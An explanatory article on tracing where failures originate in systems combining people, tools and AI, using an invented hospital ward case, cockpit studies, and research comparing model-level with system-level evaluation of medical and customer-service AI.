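# How to find where failures originate in systems of people, tools and AI

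## What counts as a failure when people and AI share a task

When people and an AI model share a task, a bad outcome can begin in the model or equally in a measurement, a form, a screen layout or a staffing decision. The study of where such failures originate draws on accident research, ergonomics (the study of how people work with equipment) and cognitive science. Most of its ideas are older than the AI systems people now apply them to. Investigators use it to work out which part of the system needs repair, which may not be the part where the trouble appeared.

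In an invented case, a patient on a hospital ward is breathing 22 times a minute at midnight. At two o'clock a healthcare assistant counts 24, which is fast for an adult at rest. She writes the number on a folded sheet in her pocket, and half an hour later she types it into the electronic record as 14. Software combines the breathing rate with the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure and shows a low risk score on the ward screen. The nurse in charge thinks the patient looks worse than he did at midnight, so she telephones the doctor despite the score, which she mentions. The doctor has two sicker patients waiting and leaves this one for the morning round, but by six the patient is in intensive care.

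The doctor formally made the decision to wait, but she based it on a phone call in which the most reassuring information was a score that the software had computed from a wrong number. The nurse chose to mention that score. Months earlier, somebody had also chosen the cut-off between "low" and "medium", which determined which patients would worry the night staff. Several people's choices shaped the decision, so looking for the one place where it happened is not very useful here.

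The ward that night was a sociotechnical system: people, tools, rules and an organisation that together carry out a task, so that changing one changes how the others work. The idea began at the Tavistock Institute, a London research body whose *Socio-Technical Systems* page lists hospital wards and supermarket self-checkouts as examples. The scoring software is decision support, meaning software that gives a person a score, alert, ranking or recommendation while the person formally decides. The record, the ward screen and the folded sheet are all artefacts, which are made things that hold or change information in the work. *Distributed Cognition and the Role of Nurses in Diagnostic Safety* (Manojlovich, Krein and Kronick, 2022) is a brief on emergency departments for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Its artefacts include the paper task sheet, often called a "brain",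 that nurses draw up at the start of a shift with the drugs due and their times.

Model-level evaluation tests what a model outputs on fixed inputs, without the people and workflow around it. For example, a tester could run the scoring software on stored patient records and compare its scores with what later happened to those patients. Nothing the software did that night would fail such a test, because 14 breaths a minute is normal and a low score was reasonable for the numbers it received. System-level evaluation tests the outcome that people, tools and model produce together. The outcome that matters on this ward is whether a deteriorating patient gets a doctor in time, so the system failed when this patient did not.

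### Where an error starts and where it surfaces

The error origin is the earliest point where the information or action departed from what the task needed. In the ward case, it is the keystroke that turned 24 into 14. A detection point is a later point where someone or something caught the error or could have. The place of harm is where the damage appeared. In the ward case, this was in the patient, hours later, under the care of a doctor who had never seen the typed figure.

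The ward could have detected the error at several points. The record system could have flagged a fall from 22 to 14 in two hours. The doctor could have asked for the readings behind the score. The nurse could have counted the breaths again, and she had the best reason to, since she already thought the patient looked worse. The score probably weakened her suspicion because it seemed to be a second opinion, although it rested on the same mistyped number.

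Airline cockpits show why it matters which things a check compares. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and licensed pilot who had flown as an observer on more than 100 airline flights, describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 prepares to land. The crew needs the minimum safe speeds for the aircraft's current weight, so one pilot reads the weight from a display and picks the matching card from a booklet, which usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds. Both pilots then set small markers on the rims of their airspeed dials to the speeds on the card. Later, as a checklist item, each pilot compares his or her own markers with the other pilot's and with the card.

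That comparison will expose a marker in the wrong position but not a wrong card, because with the wrong card, both dials and the card would agree on the wrong speeds. To catch a wrong card, a pilot has to compare the weight on it with the weight on the display, which Hutchins notes is only a few inches above where crews normally post the card. On the ward, the equivalent of the weight display was the patient's chest, which nobody went back to check.

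Where harm occurs is a poor guide to where the failure began. Suppose the assistant had typed 24 correctly and the software had still returned a low score, because its developers had trained it on patients unlike this one. The screen, the phone call and the night's outcome would have been the same. Retraining the model would help in that case, but it would not fix the error of typing 14 instead of 24. Origins can also be much less clear-cut than a typing error. The AHRQ brief describes a nurse at triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency, who records a secondary complaint as the main one or puts the patient in too low a category. That entry can then anchor what everyone afterwards thinks is wrong with the patient.

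The definition of an origin is somewhat imprecise because someone has to state what the task needed, and people on the ward may disagree about it. Some failures have no single origin. A count rounded down, a cut-off set slightly high and a phone call twenty minutes late might each be tolerable alone but cause a failure together. The accurate finding is then that the combination failed, even if one part is easier to document than the others.

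### Conditions that were there already

The assistant typed the reading half an hour late because the ward's only working computer trolley was at the far end of the corridor. The lack of a closer trolley was a latent condition, a weakness built in earlier through design or management that does harm only when other events combine with it. Nobody made an error that night by leaving the trolley where it was.

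The term "latent condition" comes from the psychologist James Reason. His article for doctors, *Human error* (2000), separates latent conditions from active failures, which are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery. Latent conditions arise from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, though Reason adds that those decisions need not have been mistaken. These conditions can make errors more likely, as understaffing and time pressure do, or leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as alarms that staff have learned not to trust. Reason compares the defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. In his model, an accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

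The distinction is useful because a manager can find and fix a latent condition, such as a missing trolley, in advance, whereas the particular form of a future slip is hard to foresee. The article offers less evidence than its influence might suggest. Reason asserts that nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions, but he gives no count. The one striking figure, that people judged about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance blameless, comes from a four-page 1997 article and concerns blame, not cause.

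An investigator who finds a latent condition after the event still has to show that it contributed. Every workplace has shortages and awkward screens, and the trolley was just as far away on the nights when nothing went wrong. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues discuss why such weaknesses can exist without producing accidents and how knowing the outcome affects the way people attribute error.

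### Work as written and work as done

The work as written is the hospital's procedure, which has the assistant enter each reading at the bedside. In the work as done, the assistant wrote the readings on a folded sheet, kept it in a pocket and typed them in as a batch at half past two. Safety researchers contrast work-as-done with work-as-imagined, a slightly wider term than "work as written" because it covers everything people assume about how a job should go, on paper or not. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomists of the 1950s.

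Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, even in principle, because every procedure assumes certain working conditions and those conditions keep changing. The people who write procedures usually do so at another time and place, with information that is partly out of date. He therefore wants managers to find out what shapes the work, keep its variation within acceptable limits, and treat the gap between procedure and practice as information. He rejects forcing staff to comply, and he also rejects rewriting the procedure to match current practice, since practice will change again. His approach seems right, but it leaves open which departures from procedure are harmless and which are dangerous, and on a ward somebody has to judge that case by case.

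For anyone tracing a failure, a vendor's diagram of how staff use the software is therefore weak evidence of how they actually use it. The hospital's own records are only somewhat better. Deutsch (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, adds "work-as-documented" to the pair. Staff document care for billing and legal protection as well as for each other, often from memory some time later. On the invented ward, the record would show a normal breathing rate at 2.30, and an auditor working only from the record would see nothing wrong. Deutsch notes that watching people work is also imperfect, because they change what they do when they know someone is watching.

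### How the whole system became the thing to study

The idea of studying people and equipment as one system came out of British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute was studying why productivity in the newly nationalised mines lagged behind mechanisation. Ken Bamforth, a research fellow at the institute and a former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. He and the social scientist Eric Trist published *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951). Longwall mining used machinery to work one very long coal face, where small teams had once dug shorter faces by hand. Trist recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that the old teams had been responsible for the whole cycle of work. The longwall method gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors.

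The clearest numbers came later, when researchers in the Durham coalfield compared two longwall faces that Trist describes as alike in conditions, equipment and personnel. On one face, groups of 40 to 50 men swapped jobs and arranged shifts among themselves. Output there was 25 percent higher, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were cut in half. This is a founder's account of his own team's project, and a comparison of two coal faces is weak statistical evidence. It still illustrates the basic point, because the machinery was the same on both faces and no test of it could have revealed the difference.

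In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods, an engineering psychologist at Westinghouse, examined a hypothetical "computer consultant" of the kind AI developers were then building. The program asks for data and offers a solution, which the user can accept or override. Its designers consider it effective if its solutions are usually correct. Woods pointed out that the user is left to fetch data for the machine and filter out its bad answers. The user is also responsible for the result but has little practical authority over it, because they can only accept or reject the program's answer. Some users in that position will reject every answer, and others will accept answers without judging them.

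Woods proposed treating person and machine as a single "joint cognitive system" and judging it by their joint performance, which could be worse than the machine's alone. His article is an argument about design that uses an imaginary consultant and is not based on a trial. He conceded that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's answers, which is the nurse's job on the invented ward.

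In the 1990s, Hutchins asked how a cockpit holds information and how that information changes form as it moves, questions that cognitive scientists usually ask about a mind. In the landing routine, the memory for speeds is partly in the pilots' heads and partly in the card, the spoken call-outs and the markers on the dials. Hutchins argues that a complete theory of one pilot's memory would not explain how the cockpit remembers. Researchers call this approach distributed cognition, the study of thinking as work done across people and artefacts, traced through the information that passes between them. His paper is a stylised account of normal landings, not a study of accidents, but it helps with finding errors because it shows that much of the information is out in the open, where an observer can see it go wrong.

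### Why "human error" and "the AI got it wrong" explain so little

In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the imprecise observations. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, cite the case as an early example of a verdict of human error that closer study overturned. Dismissing Kinnebrook left the systematic factors in place, so they would have affected a successor too. Reason claims more generally that similar circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is present.

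Woods and Cook (1999), in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, complain that investigations usually stop at "human error", and that the learning stops there too. Cook, Woods and Miller (1997), in *A Tale of Two Stories*, call the result a "first story", an easy account with one person or one cause, such as someone forgetting to check the allergy history. Such a story can be true. The assistant on the ward did mistype the number, but the remedy that follows from this story is to tell her to type more carefully, which leaves the next assistant with the same folded sheet and the same half-hour delay.

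"The AI got it wrong" could mean that the model gave a correct reading a low score or a false reading a high one, that the hospital set the cut-off too high, or that the screen showed the score beside the wrong patient's name. A software developer can fix the first of these problems but can't change a cut-off that the hospital controls.

People can still be responsible for failures. James Reason accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious, and he wants organisations to agree on a line between blameless and blameworthy conduct. Some models are also bad, and an investigation may conclude that one was. It would still have to explain how the model came to be used on the ward and why nobody who used its scores noticed the problem.

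## Why a model's test score does not show how the system will fail

The vendor of the invented ward's scoring software would probably offer a hospital a model-level evaluation result, such as the percentage of deteriorating patients that the model flags. Even if accurate, that percentage would not account for the half-hour delay in typing or what a nurse does with a score she doubts.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the general case in one line:

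B = f(M, S, C)

B is the system's behaviour in use, and M is the model, meaning its trained weights. S is the scaffolding, everything engineers put around the model, such as its standing instructions, memory, search tools and screen. C is the context, which includes the users, the task and the people who oversee the work. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether an AI system behaves as the people who build and use it intend, but the reasoning also applies to accuracy.

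In one example, two clinical deployments use the same model with identical weights. The first passes a clinician's question straight to the model and returns its first answer. The second requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. A clinician who asks about a drug interaction gets an immediate answer from the first and a request for more information from the second. A test of the weights gives both deployments the same score, so nobody can tell from that score which one is safer.

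If a system's behaviour depends on three things and a tester measures only one, the tester can't work out the behaviour unless the other two are fixed or make no difference. This follows logically, but finding out how much difference the other two make requires evidence.

The idea predates the formula. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) warned that computer scientists who limit a problem to the algorithm leave out the people and institutions that help determine whether an outcome is fair. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed separate tests of a model's capability, of how people use it and of its wider effects. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing or phishing.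 Vishwarupe and colleagues add a count of what current tests score and a small experiment.

### Even a model test includes some scaffolding

Testing M alone is difficult because the tester has to choose a form for both the question and the answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Its main finding was that the feature under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The test required the model to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

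In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of that figure came from the answer format. They wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each of two formats, changing nothing else. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models sent the patient to the emergency department in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could write freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

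Free-text answers do not always score better. When the same researchers ran the original study's own cases through six models, under-triage of emergencies was 17% with the original format and 50% in free text. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the two language models marking the answers placed one category below "emergency department now". The emergency figures come from only four written cases, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate what the models recommended from how the marking treated it. Each figure depends on the models, the answer format and the marking rule together, so it is hard to say which one is the models' own error rate.

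### What the benchmarks score

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained outside coders read the papers and documentation behind 16 benchmarks. The coders gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight features of interaction, such as whether it tests how a model handles a vague request. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

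None of the 16 benchmarks received a point for scoring whether the output helps a user to check it, for example by citing evidence or stating uncertainty. Only τ-bench, a customer-service test, received even partial credit for scoring the user's control over how the model works. Making the ward screen show "14 breaths, down from 22" beside the low score would not improve a model's result on any of these benchmarks.

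The row of zeros is partly due to strict marking. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, partial credit for its explanation metrics. The other gave none because those metrics serve researchers and not users, and the final score was zero. A more generous coder might have awarded a few single points, but that would not change the overall result much. The researchers also chose the 16 benchmarks for influence and relevance, so the sample does not cover every benchmark.

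Collecting data from real users does not fix the problem by itself. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote on the answers, scored 4 points out of 16. Arena-Hard, which uses test questions filtered from Chatbot Arena, scored 1. WildBench takes its 1,024 tasks from more than a million real conversations but marks a single response to each task against a checklist, so the marking ignores most of what made the conversations realistic.

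### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 questions on medicine, law and technology. Twelve of the questions lacked information needed for a good answer. Each model answered each question under four system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which prompt the model had been given.

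One of the four prompts told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. On the 12 incomplete questions, this prompt raised Claude's average score for help with checking from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with all four prompts. Llama averaged 1.25 with the plain prompt and 0.50 with this one, although the variation across its four prompts could be chance (p = 0.063). An instruction that works with one model may therefore not work with its replacement.

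The experiment is small, with 12 incomplete questions per model and prompt, and no users took part. The coders recorded whether an answer contained aids to checking, but nobody measured whether a person could use them to catch an error. The coders discussed their disagreements before scoring the same transcripts again, which probably inflates their reported agreement. GPT-4o's flat score is puzzling because the paper illustrates the checking prompt with a GPT-4o conversation about potassium supplements, in which the model lists assumptions and proposes a blood test. That conversation was not part of the blinded test, but it suggests that GPT-4o can follow such a prompt at least some of the time.

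### Four steps between a patient and a doctor

A model can score well while the system that uses it gets poor results. In an invented example, 100 patients on a group of wards deteriorate. The record is complete in time for 90% of them, and the model flags 85% of those. A nurse relays 70% of the flags to a doctor, who acts on 80% of those relayed. About 43 patients get help (100 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 42.8).

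| Patients remaining after each step | As things are | With a perfect model | With perfect relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record complete in time | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Model flags the patient | 76.5 | 90 | 76.5 |
| Nurse relays the flag | 53.6 | 63 | 76.5 |
| Doctor acts | 42.8 | 50.4 | 61.2 |

This model would score 85% on a test with complete records, about twice the share of patients who get help. Replacing it with a perfect model would help about 8 more patients, while perfect relaying would help about 18 more. A hospital that knew only the 85% score would have no reason to examine the relaying.

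Each rate in the chain is conditional on the step before. The nurse's 70% is a share of the flags that reach her, and the doctor's 80% is a share of the cases she passed on. Multiplying the rates is valid as long as they all come from the same wards and patients. Changing one rate while holding the others fixed assumes that the others would stay the same, which is often doubtful.

A real model usually catches more patients by flagging more people, including some who are fine. Nurses who see more false alarms may relay fewer flags, and if their rate fell from 70% to below about 60%, the perfect model would help fewer patients than the old one did. Staff could instead relay more flags once they trusted the model. If nurses relayed every flag, doctors would receive over 40% more calls about deteriorating patients, and the whole gain would disappear if they then acted on only 56% of them. The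 arithmetic shows where to look first, but it leaves out patients whom a nurse rescues without a flag, and dividing the loss fairly among the steps takes more careful measurement.

### When members of the public use the model

The best-known measurement of such a gap comes from a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice*, 2026, a Reuters story). They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked each to say what the medical problem was and what to do about it. The team randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use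 any other method and mostly typed symptoms into a search engine (Science News, *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

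The people using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. A developer could not have predicted this from the 94.9% score alone.

When naming the condition, people using a model scored at least 60 percentage points lower than the model alone. When choosing what to do, they scored at least 12 points lower, but the models on their own were already wrong in over 40% of cases, so better conversation alone would not have fixed that advice.

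Models tested alone received the whole scenario in writing, but participants using a model had to decide which details to give it, as a patient would. Newsmax reports that the team read about 30 conversations closely and found that people left out information or got it wrong, and that models gave misleading or incorrect replies. Two participants had the same scenario of bleeding on the brain. One reported the "worst headache ever", a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and the model correctly advised going to hospital. The other described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room.

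The origin of that second error is debatable. The participant left out the telling phrase, but a triage nurse would probably have asked how bad the headache was and how suddenly it came on. Two public accounts of the study emphasize different sources of error, though both could describe the same conversation. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) stresses the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information, while CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half the mistakes appeared to be user error.

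The participants were acting out an illness from a script, and people who are really in pain might describe it better or worse. Most had no medical training, so the figures do not apply to nurses and doctors, although professionals also follow wrong advice at times. Developers released all three models in April and May 2024, so the size of the gap today is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with current models. Newsmax reports that the team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time.

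### Will better models shrink the gap?

According to CNA, OpenAI responded to the Bean study by saying that the tested model is no longer in use and that newer ones answer health questions significantly better, citing internal data. This objection is partly valid for a chatbot that talks directly to patients, because a better model can ask for details missing from a poor description. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free-text answers to the emergency cases made the urgency depend on something the patient was to check or report. A patient at home can reply with that information, which a single-question test does not allow.

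The objection is weaker for the ward. A better model might flag 14 as an odd reading after 22, but it cannot count the patient's breaths or make the phone call. In the four-step example, half the patients would still go without help even with a perfect model, unless the staff changed what they do. So the benefit of a better model depends on how much of the ward's loss a model can prevent.

### Do system tests confuse the model with the engineering around it?

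Suppose the hospital changes models and more patients get help. The new model may be better, or someone may have redesigned the screen in the same month. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to a version of this objection, that model tests are cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories, whereas every deployment is different. They propose controlling the scaffolding, so that a tester can compare models within the same scaffold or different scaffolds around the same model.

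With the plain prompt, Llama gave more help with checking than Claude (1.25 against 0.42), but with the checking prompt, Claude gave more than Llama (2.00 against 0.50). A laboratory that tested only one prompt would not see that the other reverses the ranking. The reversal may not be reliable with so few transcripts, but a fair comparison seems to need several scaffolds, including the one the buyer will use.

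The hospital first wants to measure how the people, tools and model perform together, because its patients depend on the whole arrangement. But if the result is bad, someone has to decide what to repair, and a combined measurement does not identify which part failed. The usage data that companies already collect, such as clicks and completed tasks, will not identify it either, because it does not show whether a user could have caught a wrong answer.

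### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. When Bean's team tried this, the simulated patients did better than the real participants and did not accurately reflect how people behaved, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison on τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. In the same 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers for the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

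The transcripts suggest that simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they were less vague and impatient than people. Only 1% of the messages from a GPT-4o simulator were short, against 29% of those from people, and 49% were polite, against about 15%. A simulated customer often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. With four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour, however, the agent did worse than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble in following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

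An agent's test score also depends on the simulated customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer, and the success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The study also tested the agent on 18 tasks with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among American participants, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on one simulator would not have seen this gap between dialects.

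Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones too hard. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. Selecting tasks by those failures may explain part of the difference, because the agent would probably have done better on some of them in a sixth run with the same simulator.

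Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad, repeatable comparisons, followed by a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking of agents holds. This approach is sensible for customer service, but their participants were also role-playing, and a simulator for the ward would have to imitate a doctor with two sicker patients waiting. Such a simulator would need to be compared with real doctors before anyone trusted it, and a trial on the ward may be the only way to do that.

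### What a test of the model does establish

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for more tests of whole interactions but also defends the older tests, which use fixed tasks. Fixed tasks let researchers compare many models in the same way and repeat the comparison later. They suit work such as translation or summarising, where the question contains most of the relevant evidence and the answer does not change what happens next.

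Tests of the model also help trace a failure. On the invented ward, an investigator could rerun the software with the correct breathing rate to see whether the typing error was the only fault. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a widely used sepsis warning model from the software company Epic that missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of patients, despite strong internal test results. Comparing alerts with diagnoses is enough to expose such a weakness, without observing nurses. The paper collects cases in which test scores did not match usefulness, so it cannot show how often that happens.

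People and scaffolding can make up for a model's errors as well as add their own. A model-level result therefore does not seem to be a general upper bound on how well the deployed system can do, although Vishwarupe and colleagues treat it as one. In their own experiment, a different prompt raised Claude's score almost fivefold compared with the plain prompt. On the invented ward, the nurse phoned the doctor despite the low score, and if the doctor had been less busy, her call might have kept the patient out of intensive care.

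Their proposal for reporting results does not depend on that rule. They want anyone who publishes a score to state which combinations of model, scaffolding and context it covers, and they accept "not measured" as an answer. A vendor's entry for the ward software might read "85% of deteriorating patients flagged, on complete stored records; nurses' and doctors' responses not measured."

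## Following information through people, tools and AI

To learn what its nurses and doctors do with a risk score, a hospital has to send someone to watch them. An observer can't write down everything that happens on a busy ward, so they need a rule for what to record. The rule in distributed cognition is to follow the information. The observer notes each form the information takes between the patient and the decision, called a representation, and who or what turns it into the next one. The number on the assistant's folded sheet was one representation of the patient's breathing, and the low score on the ward screen was a later one.

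### How a cockpit remembers

The best-known worked example is Hutchins's 1995 analysis of a landing routine in which two pilots look up their speeds on a card and set markers on their dials. He first describes the routine as a pilot might, listing who does what. He then describes only what an observer could see or hear in the cockpit, and finally what the pilots have to do in their heads. This order helps because the visible part limits what the mental part has to explain. For example, an observer who has seen a pilot match a weight to a printed card doesn't need to suppose that the pilot knows the speeds by heart.

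An airliner's wing needs a different shape for slow flight, so the crew extends panels called slats and flaps in stages as the aircraft slows. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew looks up these speeds on a card for that weight. In Hutchins's illustrations, the weight display shows 121,600 pounds, so the crew uses the card for 122,000. It lists a minimum of 227 knots with everything retracted and 177 with the slats out, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. One pilot reads the speeds aloud, the other repeats them, and both slide markers to those speeds on their airspeed dials. They do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they have time to spare. When the aircraft slows ten to fifteen minutes later, the pilot who is flying only has to watch the needle approach a marker and call for the next flap setting.

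The speeds take several forms on the way, and each can fail differently. The printed card lasts for the life of the aircraft, and the crew can't change it. A spoken number is gone at once, so the other pilot has to be listening. A marker stays where the pilot put it through any number of interruptions. Hutchins thinks the most common slip in reading the card is probably swapping two digits. If the pilot reading aloud does that, the other pilot will repeat the wrong number, and only a second look at the card will reveal the mistake.

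Hutchins argues that the markers, usually called memory aids, do nothing for a pilot's memory. Instead of remembering a speed, reading the dial and comparing two numbers, the pilot has the easier job of judging how close the needle is to the marker. The cockpit as a whole does the remembering. A risk score similarly changes a nurse's job from weighing four readings to looking at one result. That is also easier, but a nurse who sees only the result can't notice a breathing rate that makes no sense.

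Crews also use their equipment in ways its designers never planned. On the final approach, an orange marker shows the target speed, and the pilot who is not flying must call out any difference of more than five knots. The base of the marker covers about ten knots on the dial, so the pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of the base. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a Boeing speed dial told Hutchins that the specifications did not state the width of the base. A manufacturer could therefore narrow the marker for a good reason and remove a safety check that no design document mentions.

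### Tracing a task in six steps

Hutchins's paper demonstrates the analysis but gives no instructions. The *Distributed Cognition* section of the textbook *Interaction Design* says there is no single way to do such an analysis and no off-the-shelf manual, which is a common and fair complaint about the approach. The following procedure combines the textbook's advice with Hutchins's example, and another analyst might reasonably order the steps differently.

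1. Choose a task whose result someone can check, and draw the boundary around whatever affects that result. On the invented ward, the task is to get a deteriorating patient to a doctor in time. The distant computer trolley falls inside the boundary because it delayed the typing.
2. List every representation, including those that nobody designed. The folded sheet belongs on the list. So does the nurse's impression that the patient looked worse, although an observer can only infer what she was thinking.
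3. Record who or what turns each representation into the next. The assistant turned chest movements into a count and later into a typed figure. The software turned that figure into part of a score, and the nurse mentioned the score on the phone.
4. Mark what each change loses, adds or delays. The typing came half an hour late and lost the true figure. The score left out the midnight reading of 22. The nurse added her own opinion of the patient.
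5. Mark who could notice an error at each point, and with what information.
6. Compare the trace with the official procedure, and note the workarounds, which are the unofficial ways in which people get the job done.

Analysts can easily overestimate who could have noticed an error. If the doctor had asked the nurse for the patient's latest breathing rate, she would have heard "14", which would have reassured her further. She also needed the midnight reading. Only the assistant had seen the figure 24, but she would have had to look at the record again to discover that the figure had been recorded wrongly. A person's "horizon of observation" is researchers' term for what that person can see or hear from where they work. An analyst who writes "the doctor could have checked" should also write what the doctor would have seen.

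For workarounds, the textbook advises analysts to describe the official routine alongside what people do to cope with its demands. They should then highlight any point where someone spent too long on something, made an error with a system or passed on a message incorrectly. Each of these points raises a narrow question, such as why the assistant did not type the reading at the bedside. The analyst can then consider whether the cause was poor communication, too much work or a fault in the technology.

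A workaround often shows that the official tools don't show information in a form people need. Wilson, Daniel and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review of distributed cognition in acute care clinical decision-making*, found that many electronic records served mainly as archives, so staff kept personal notes and to-do lists of what they needed during the shift. A manager who bans such notes because they delay data entry may remove the only place where a nurse would have seen two readings side by side.

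### Where does the system end?

The instruction to include "whatever affects the result" gives the analyst a lot of freedom. The doctor's two sicker patients, the staffing budget and the committee that bought the software all affected the result on the ward. Furniss, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring medical device design and use through layers of Distributed Cognition*, ask how far such systems extend, a question they say earlier work on distributed cognition had not discussed.

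Where an analyst draws the system's boundary can change the diagnosis. Furniss and colleagues describe a ward where staff blamed the manufacturer for a device that kept sounding alarms, but the alarms depended on a setting that hospital management controlled. An analyst who studied only the nurse and the device would probably have repeated the staff's mistake, and the hospital might have waited a long time for a fix from the manufacturer.

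They answer this by working outwards in layers, starting with one person using one device and then adding more of the organisation around them, an approach they tried on a blood glucose meter in a cancer ward. The layers help an analyst notice what a narrow study would miss, but they do not determine where to stop. Two careful analysts could still stop in different places, so each should at least state what they left out and why. If the analysis reaches managers and regulators, a control-structure map, which shows who directs each process and what feedback they receive, is usually more suitable than a list of representations.

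### DiCoT

Ann Blandford and Dominic Furniss developed DiCoT, short for Distributed Cognition for Teamwork, to give analysts more structure. They first used it in an ambulance control room. An analyst using DiCoT builds five models of the same work, each focused on one aspect. In the invented ward, the analyst could find material for all five.

| Model | What it covers | On the invented ward |
|---|---|---|
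| Information flow | How information moves between people and changes form | Count, folded sheet, record, score, phone call |
| Artefacts | How the design of tools affects the thinking that people do with them | The screen shows a score without the readings behind it |
| Physical layout | How the arrangement of the space helps or hinders information | The only working trolley is at the far end of the corridor |
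| Social structure | Who is responsible for what, and who knows what | The nurse is worried, but the doctor decides when to come |
| Change over time | How the tools and practices came to be as they are | Somebody set the cut-off for "low" months earlier |

Each model comes with principles that the analyst can use as a checklist. One principle concerns information hubs, the people through whom most messages pass. The analyst looks at what helps a hub do this job and what happens when the hub is unavailable. The nurse in charge was a hub, because the assistant's reading, the score and her own impression all reached the doctor through her.

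The method is still fairly loosely defined. Furniss and colleagues count 18 principles, while the textbook reports that Furniss and Blandford identified 22 in the literature. Later researchers added principles about time. In *Learning Contextual Inquiry and Distributed Cognition*, Berndt, Furniss and Blandford (2014) say that no single authoritative guide exists, and they describe with unusual frankness what this means for a beginner.

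Erik Berndt was an intern with a background in psychology who had never seen an operating theatre at work. He spent 40 hours watching anaesthetists during eleven operations at a London hospital, and kept a diary of his difficulties. For the first five weeks, he used Contextual Inquiry, an older method from which DiCoT takes some of its diagrams. In the second week he wrote that he had "mainly unstructured, chaotic data". He then spent five weeks on DiCoT. Learning it took two weeks instead of the planned one, because he had to piece the method together from papers that used its models in different ways.

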